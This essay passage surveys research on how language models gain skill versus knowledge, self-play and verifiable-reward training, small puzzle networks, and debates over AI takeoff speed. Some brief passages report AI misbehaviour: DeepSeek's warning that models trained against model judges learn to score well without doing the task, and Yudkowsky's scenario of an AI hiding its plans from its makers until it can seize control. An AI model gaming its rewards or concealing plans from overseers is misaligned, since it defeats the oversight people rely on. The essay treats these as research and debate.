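Training data contains both facts, such as the date of a battle, and methods, such as how to solve an equation, and the debate about general ability is largely about methods. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined which documents a model relies on when it recalls facts and when it applies methods. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would have changed if a given document had counted for more in training. The study covered models with seven billion and 35 billion weights, and 2.5 billion tokens of their training text.

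For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type. It usually showed how to solve such problems, for example with a formula or a piece of code, without containing the answer. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying general strategies to the mathematical problems rather than looking up answers.

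The researchers could search only a small part of the training text, and their reasoning questions covered just three simple kinds of mathematics. Influence functions are also approximations, so they can't show that a model trained without these documents would have failed.

Later experiments changed the training itself. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks trained first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as copying the input. The networks developed reusable parts that helped with later tasks. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a warm-up on similar abstract sequences improved ordinary pretraining on prose, code and mathematics. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so whatever the networks gained from them was closer to skill than to knowledge. A short program can generate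 any number of them, so this kind of content doesn't depend on centuries of human writing.

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and his colleagues examined how Llama 3 and other models do arithmetic. They found that the models use a collection of neurons with narrow rules, rather than a table of memorised sums or a general method for addition. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division, and together they pick out the right answer. This looks more like Hanson's many small tools than like a single insight, although ordinary training produced them all.

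### How much a weight can hold

If facts and skills compete for the same weights, the amount each weight can store matters. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on invented biographies, which let the researchers know exactly which facts the training data contained. They found that a network can store about two bits of retrievable knowledge per weight. The next year, John Morris and his colleagues trained networks on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and measured a raw capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

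The smaller version of Llama 3 has eight billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its weights can hold roughly 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about one bit for every 520 tokens, far too little to record the text, so the network has to keep what recurs and drop most of the rest. Morris's group found that their networks memorised small datasets and started to generalise once the data exceeded what the networks could store.

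Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with seven billion weights could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. In their experiments, however, networks trained on a mix of useful text and junk stored far less of the knowledge in the useful text. This may be one reason filters like the one in DataComp-LM help small networks so much.

Jack Merullo and his colleagues at the company Goodfire tried in 2025 to separate memorised text from general ability inside trained models. They measured how sharply a model's prediction error, averaged over many texts, rises when its weights move in a particular direction. The error rises steeply along directions used for many texts and barely changes along a direction used for one memorised passage. When they removed the directions with little rise, the models lost nearly all their ability to recite training text but did about as well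 as before on tests of logical reasoning. Scores on arithmetic and factual recall fell by between about a seventh and a third. Knowledge and reasoning are therefore partly separable, and basic arithmetic behaves more like recall than like reasoning.

### A model with the facts taken out

Andrej Karpathy, the author of nanoGPT, has proposed deliberately separating ability from knowledge. In June 2025 he described a *cognitive core*, a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability. It would recognise the name of William the Conqueror but have to look up when his reign ended. Speaking to Patel that October, he said that pretraining both fills a network with knowledge and teaches it to think, and that the knowledge may be hindering the thinking. He guessed that a billion weights might eventually be enough for such a model.

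Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, comes closest to a test of whether a model can reason well while knowing few facts. It has 14 billion weights, and its developers trained it largely on text that larger models had generated to teach reasoning. On difficult science questions it scored 56%, against 51% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On short factual questions it scored 3%, against GPT-4o's 39%, partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline when unsure. A model can evidently reason well about science without knowing many facts of other kinds.

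Phi-4 was trained partly on the output of GPT-4o, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its science score also depends on a good deal of scientific knowledge. Phi-4 therefore doesn't show that anyone could build such a model without the facts. A cognitive core made this way would be a compact extract from a vast amount of content.

Keeping the facts outside the network is also hard. In 2021 DeepMind built RETRO, which looks up passages in a database of two trillion tokens as it writes. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the weights. Two years later, Tobias Norlund and his colleagues found that most of the gain from looking things up came from passages that the database shared with the test text, so RETRO was often copying. A model also needs enough knowledge to decide what to look up and judge whether the result makes sense. Lenat made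 a similar argument for Cyc.

Researchers can also vary content while keeping a modern design by training a model only on old text. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no programming languages. With a few Python functions in its prompt, it solved some simple programming exercises, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model of the same design trained on modern web pages solved far more of the exercises. Misread characters in scanned books probably explain some of the difference, but the modern model had also read a great deal of code.

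## Learning without human examples: what has worked and what has not

Talkie learned only from old text, all of it written by people. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights with no human games to learn from, and it did better without them because self-play gave it unlimited practice and the rules of Go determined who had won. Researchers have since tried to give more general systems the same advantages, but most have kept only the automatic scoring and started from pretrained models instead of random weights.

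### Rewards for answers a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how researchers at DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without showing it any worked solutions. They collected about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, all with answers that a program could check. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether one is right.

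At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program then compared every answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

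DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave the most common answer. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

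Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. The formula shows why this mattered. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so a network with random weights would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because every game of Go has a winner. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly explains that the pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already suggest plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

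Two studies from 2025 suggest that this kind of training may bring out existing ability more than it adds new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models' first attempts, but the original models solved more problems when both versions had hundreds of attempts at each. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen mathematics models with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other developers gained little from random rewards. Both groups used smaller models and shorter training runs than DeepSeek did, so their findings may not apply fully to DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

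The method also depends on the checker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored only 47% on a test of following instructions. R1, which also trained on human-edited examples and on ratings from other models, scored 83%. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did slightly better than R1 on difficult science questions, so the human examples mainly made the model easier to use. For tasks such as writing, no program can reliably score the result. A second model can score it instead, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model in training then tends to find ways to score well without doing the task well.

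### Models that set their own problems

People still chose the questions DeepSeek used for training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model may have to predict the 7, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

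The model also earns a reward for the problems it sets. If *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − *s*, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The model therefore does best by setting problems it can only just solve, and these get harder as it improves. The researchers started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

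Zhao and colleagues tested the models on standard collections of programming and mathematics problems that people had written.

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

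The gains in mathematics are the most interesting, because the model practised only on programs. Similar models that practised on programming problems chosen by people gained, on average, less than one point in mathematics. The Qwen model with seven billion weights did slightly better overall than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human questions.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model, however. Llama gained about three points overall, and the Qwen model of similar size gained about ten. Developers had trained the Qwen models on large amounts of code, so practice seems to build on what a model has already learned from text. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the second stage of training. *SPADE* (2026), a later self-play project, notes that such methods rely on outside data to varying degrees.

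Much of the work in 2026 tried to extend self-play beyond short programs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies it to long tasks and divides the reward into parts that can be verified separately. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most existing work concerns code and mathematics because those fields have reliable checkers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and solver, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) aims to do without a checker. Both would have to overcome the problem that DeepSeek's researchers had with using models as judges.

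### Self-play from random weights

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero for general prediction. Two networks start from random weights. The generator writes programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The learner trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time, as a language model trains to predict text.

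The hard part was deciding which programs were worth writing. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Instead, they rewarded the generator when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights in the same direction they had moved over roughly the second half of training so far. Output that the learner has mastered barely moves its weights, and random output moves them in unrelated directions, so both earn little reward.

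The generator soon wrote programs that printed recognisable sequences. It produced the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas picking programs at random would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds. The learner's predictions also improved on text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its penalty fell smoothly as the compute, C, went up:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is a minimum that more compute can't lower, and A and α are constants that depend on the kind of data. The exponents α were similar to those of networks trained directly on such data.

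The learner could also pick up some new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its prompt. When the task was adding numbers, it got the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half right after eight. Networks trained on randomly chosen programs showed little sign of this ability.

This is good evidence that compute alone can produce some general skill at finding patterns, but it doesn't show that self-play can replace reading. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and networks trained on sentences from artificial grammars predicted text and code better than they did. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the networks. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many kinds of data share, such as copying and recursion, from facts about a particular world, which they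 say can come only from contact with that world. Self-play can therefore supply only the shared structure.

### Small networks on puzzles

Other researchers avoided pretraining by choosing a narrower target. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

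In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million weights with a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, a division inspired by ideas about the brain. They trained it on roughly a thousand examples of each type of puzzle. That October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network of seven million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, and in each cycle it updates the scratchpad six times and then the draft. It can repeat this process many times before answering.

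| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, as measured by ARC Prize | 32% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, as measured by ARC Prize | 2% | 6.2% |
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, measured both on unpublished puzzles. Its scores are lower, but still impressive for networks thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

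ARC Prize also tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered. Its most distinctive feature, the division into slow and fast parts, made very little difference, and an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Repeated refinement, a less prominent part of the method, mattered much more. The network takes its own answer as input and trains to improve it, and doing this eight times instead of once roughly doubled the score. Recolouring, rotating and reflecting the puzzles to make more training examples was also essential, though 300 variations worked about as well as the original 1,000. The Tiny Recursive Model, published two months later, showed again that repeated refinement worked without the elaborate architecture.

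The improvement loop is part of the learning procedure, so it counts as architecture, and this compact idea produced a real gain. But the systems are much less general than their scores suggest. They train on the example pairs from the puzzles they are tested on, though not on the answers, and learn a separate label for each puzzle. Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model solved nothing when they replaced the correct label with a blank or random one. The systems therefore need more training for each new puzzle, whereas a person just looks at the examples.

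The networks can't read text, and they don't transfer between types of puzzle either. Researchers train separate ones for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the best design varies by puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model design without attention got 87.4% on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went furthest in removing training data. In 2025 they trained a network of only 76,000 weights from scratch on each ARC puzzle, searching for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. This method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes for each. A good principle can evidently do a lot with almost no content when the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but most tasks outside puzzles don't contain that information.

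### The case for an undiscovered design

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a far better AI design exists and nobody has found it. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and he considers current progress a set of workarounds that take enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that the brain's design fits in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories of what the cortex's six or so layers do, but they disagree, and nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does. He concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm has not yet been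 discovered.

He also thinks people misunderstand what generality would look like. Economists expect engineers to adapt AI to each new job, and many AI researchers expect AI to take over that work. Byrnes thinks this adaptation won't be necessary. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can learn it. As an example of what current systems can't do, he gives writing a business plan, founding a company and building it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to manage this.

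Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which Byrnes thinks takes them quickly to roughly the limit of existing knowledge and leaves no clear way beyond it. He expects a brain-like system to resemble AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch but could then keep improving. The deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammar they had never heard or seen, and Byrnes points out that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do that. He guesses that training a system of human ability would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² calculations, a sixteenth of GPT-3's total. The guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He also thinks a brain-like system would become superhuman very soon after it first looked useful.

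An obvious objection is that if such a design existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom stay undiscovered for long once they are possible, but offers wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem that may have an elegant solution. The comparison with mathematics is the better one, because nobody spent billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases, as companies have with AI.

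His argument from the cortex shows that a compact design can learn a very wide range of skills. It doesn't show that such a design needs little content, since people are taught for some twenty years, or that it would be easy to write down. A commenter on the post argues that the brain seems much more complicated than a language model, and that although a 30-page guide could explain the main ideas of a modern language model, the field needed many years of research to find them. The commenter also suggests that developers would probably combine an early version of any new design with imitation of human text to get useful results sooner. If so, the new design might well arrive as an improvement to language models.

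David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a related case in an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think developers have nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. A model trained to reason like people of a thousand years ago would have explained the world in religious terms, and imitation alone would not have led it to modern physics. They want systems to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on what happens in the world. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep over many months.

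Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more, each of which a proof checker could verify. But mathematics has a fast and perfect checker, while a plan to improve someone's sleep may take months to produce one result, which could have several causes. Unlike Byrnes's argument, theirs doesn't depend on a single missing insight. Much of what they propose could be done as further training for language models, and to some extent it already is.

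Several companies are betting on versions of these views. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which was reportedly seeking about $1 billion in early 2026, before it had published any results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. He said in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do, but his company had published no research by then. Sutton works with Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, which in 2025 demonstrated a robot that learns Atari games by watching a real screen and moving a real joystick. Sapient has published a more concrete result than any of these with its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but ARC Prize traced most of that result to something other than the model's new architecture.

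### Models that keep getting broader

Language models, meanwhile, have kept getting better at tasks that seemed to need other kinds of system. In July 2024, AlphaProof and another specialised DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems, working from the ordinary wording within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours a day.

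The same happened with Chollet's puzzles. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests, far ahead of the Tiny Recursive Model, and later models have done better still. The small networks were much cheaper to build, but GPT-5.2 Pro can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a legal letter. Its lead comes partly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so a method that started with games has broadened the abilities of models trained on text, without replacing that training.

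Language models have even made some progress towards passing Byrnes's test of running a company. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second trial later that year, newer models mostly made a profit, though people could still trick them. Running a shop is far simpler than running a company that earns $1 billion a year, but if language models were the wrong kind of system for such work, they might have improved less in a few months.

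Byrnes could reply that engineers achieve these gains by adding tools, practice tasks and supervision, which people need less. He has a point about the amount of engineering, but a person who takes up industrial design also relies on courses, textbooks and colleagues, so the difference is one of degree and may shrink.

### What would decide it

The success or failure of language models wouldn't settle whether a much more efficient design exists, so the two sides are not exact opposites. If a language model founded a company and built it up to $1 billion a year without help, Byrnes would be wrong about language models, but such a design might still exist. If language models stopped improving, that wouldn't show that it exists. Byrnes expects the new design to look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people, so the lack of results so far counts against him only a little. It still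 counts because, as Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero in 2017, every year without a breakthrough is slight evidence against expecting one.

A better test would limit the amount of human text. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the early teens. GPT-3 was trained on about 2,000 times as much. Suppose a system were trained on only those 100 million words but could practise on its own as much as its developers liked. Testers would then give it textbooks on several unrelated subjects, chosen after its training ended, and compare it with a model trained on trillions of words. If the system learned the subjects as well as the other model, using one set of weights throughout, most of those trillions of words would have been a substitute for a better way of learning, and Byrnes and Yudkowsky would be right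 about the main point. If it needed far more text before it could make use of the textbooks, the evidence would favour Hanson's view that a mind needs a vast stock of content before it can learn well.

Cowsik and colleagues suggest combining self-play with ordinary pretraining, an experiment that researchers could run sooner. Researchers could usefully measure how much less text a network needs after self-play. If a network that has practised on generated programs needs half as much text to reach a given score, and a tenth as much after a hundred times more practice, compute can replace much of what people have written. Compute can't do this if the network still needs half as much text however long it practises.

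## Whether capability will jump

The success of compact designs trained on vast amounts of text leaves claim (c) open, the claim that gains will come suddenly and to one project. Systems of this kind could improve through many small steps that every laboratory copies, or one laboratory could leap ahead of the rest. A leap could happen in at least four ways:

- Someone finds a new compact insight, such as the brain-like learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.
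- A developer suddenly spends far more on training a known design than anyone has before.
- A steadily improving system crosses a threshold and can do something useful that it couldn't do before.
- AI systems take over enough AI research to speed up their own development.

Of the ways capability could jump, only a new insight requires architecture to be decisive, and even then the jump stays with one developer only if rivals can't copy the idea. A jump in spending can work with a design everyone already has, so it favours whoever has the most money. A system can cross a threshold because of better design, better text or more compute, and laboratories at a similar level should cross it at about the same time. Self-acceleration depends on how much each software improvement, whether a new algorithm or better training data, helps researchers find the next one.

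### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

People who argue about speed often use the same words for different things. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* gave a definition that can be checked against economic statistics, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still mean faster growth than the world has ever seen.

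To see where his line falls in a simple model, suppose AI can replace people in any job, human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output triples annually.

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output roughly doubles between years 0 and 4 and doubles again in year 5, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would come when AI output went from 12.5 units to 125. Total output would have grown by only an eighth in the years before, so the takeoff would count as fast. In both cases, most people would notice very little until about two years before the economy was unrecognisable.

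Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which should be nearly as useful. He regarded nuclear weapons as the main exception to this pattern in the history of technology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

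Yudkowsky thought that world output would probably keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He gave two reasons why earlier systems might barely affect output. Regulators decide how fast new products reach people, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time. An AI that could hide most but not all of its plans from its makers would also have a reason to wait until it could hide everything. Daniel Kokotajlo has similarly objected that people could lose control of AI before economic growth speeds up at all. These are good reasons not to rely on output as a warning sign, but they don't show that capability itself will jump, and researchers can measure capability more directly.

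### Jumps in the history of technology

Hanson judges how likely jumps are by looking at how lumpy past progress has been. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he pointed to citations, where the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total and the pattern is the same in every field. He also mentioned records for the best locomotive since about 1800, in which the largest jumps are a small part of the total improvement.

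Hanson thought lumpiness also determines how much warning people will get. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one big discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, including the next one. If it depends on thousands of small steps, it will take close to 200 years, and the chance for next year is almost zero. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. By 2026 that estimate looked much too long, mainly because steady progress was faster than he had assumed.

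Hanson also said what would change his mind. A former AI researcher, he had noticed that papers credited a system's architecture when most of the performance came from the work of adding content to it. He suggested experiments that vary the architecture and the effort separately. If a better architecture improved results by 10%, it would be useful but wouldn't change his view. If it improved them by a factor of 10 or 100, whoever found one could suddenly be far ahead of everyone else.

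Gundlach's comparison of transformers with LSTMs is close to the experiment Hanson asked for, and by Hanson's standard the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage at large scale is a big effect. That advantage still didn't put anyone far ahead, because Google published the design in 2017, when its advantage at affordable sizes was modest. A factor of 352 is also only about eight and a half doublings, or roughly four years of growth when the compute in leading training runs was doubling every six months.

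After AlphaGo's win, Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias for data on software projects. Nobody has produced quite what he requested, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers technology in general. It measures each jump by how many years early it came. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

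The researchers examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to superconductors, and found 63 advances that came at least ten years ahead of trend. Only ten were more than a century ahead of a clear trend. Such large, clear jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in the average trend. Because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, that figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology as a whole. Two of the cases came from AI. The best chess programs made no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet was not such a jump in image recognition either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

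Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, described the ten large events, and several of them resemble the possible routes for AI.

**Thresholds.** The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster gradually for sixteen years, and the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already match the record speed that liners reached in 1909. But planes couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. Similarly, an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do it was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

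Spending can produce a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but it lost money for years, and nobody built a bigger ship for about four decades.

New principles have sometimes brought sudden progress. The first atomic bombs released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while no earlier explosive had released much more than twice as much as TNT. They depended on new physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, about 140 years ahead of the trend. This looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single leap, since the record temperature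 had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

New principles therefore cause jumps, but rarely, and they accounted for only some of the ten cases. The survey provides little evidence about self-acceleration, because ships and bridges aren't used to design later ships and bridges.

### EfficientZero and the neglected corner

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by smooth curves. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that people can always find a precursor after the event. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. Nobody launched a currency the year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

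They argued about a new result, EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and his colleagues introduced in 2021. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and its average score was 2.7 times the previous best. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which trains its model of a game on only a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also compares the internal description its model predicts for the next moment with the one it computes from the actual next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

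Yudkowsky first thought this falsified Christiano's view, since it was a big leap in a field that he considered central to general AI and that DeepMind had worked on seriously. He wanted to know how much more play the older methods would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the version of MuZero that reuses old games would have needed about four times as much.

Christiano answered that a factor of four in a year wasn't far out of line with earlier progress. He guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements by factors of about four and two. The previous record for learning from so little play belonged to a small academic group, not to MuZero. The group's method already had the richer training signal but lacked MuZero's search, so combining the two was an obvious thing to try for anyone willing to do the work. He expected smooth progress where many people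 are competing for a lot of money, and very few people were competing to build systems that learn Atari games from two hours of play.

When Yudkowsky asked, Christiano agreed that his view depended on general AI coming from the mainstream rather than from some corner where little money was being made. He expected far more work to go into anything close to transforming the world than had gone into language models by 2021. He said his view would be seriously challenged by a big practical application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field.

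This was the most useful part of the exchange because it turned a dispute about curves into a question that later events could answer. So far, events have favoured Christiano. The most capable systems since 2021 have been language models, in which companies have invested heavily. If a small group found Byrnes's undiscovered design and it quickly overtook language models, Yudkowsky would have been right about the corner.

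Yudkowsky's argument for fast gains had also stopped relying on self-improvement. Replying that year to a comment from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he distinguished between a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, a system gets much better just because its developers give it more compute or training. Past the edge, it can improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky was confident only that a system well above the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann would go over the edge, though he allowed that the edge might lie below human level. Several years of steady progress therefore don't count for or against his view, and he named no score on any current measure that would show a system was near the edge.

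### Abilities that appear at a threshold

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities *emergent*. On some arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights. If abilities appear like this, nobody can predict what the next model will do by testing the current one.

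Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
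| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a test counts a long answer only when every part is right, a model whose accuracy on each part rises steadily seems to learn almost nothing between 50% and 80%, then seems to acquire a new skill between 80% and 99%. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities had appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The group also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing harsh scoring rules.

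This settled much of the dispute, but not all of it. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and his colleagues compared models by their prediction error on new text instead of by size. On some tasks every model stayed at chance until its error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Some thresholds are therefore probably real, though researchers now have good reason to check the scoring before accepting one.

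A jump that is only an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring can matter as much to users as a real threshold, because an engineer has little use for a program that is mostly right. If an AI has to take 100 steps without a mistake, it finishes 37% of the time with 99% reliability per step and 90% of the time with 99.9%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a system nobody would trust with the work into one most people would. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar illustration, in which an AI's IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society.

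Such thresholds support Yudkowsky's view that capability can jump suddenly. They give little support to the idea that one project will be far ahead, since a rival whose model is nearly as reliable per step will reach the same point soon after. Anyone who measures the reliability of the individual steps can also predict the thresholds.

### What the current measurements show

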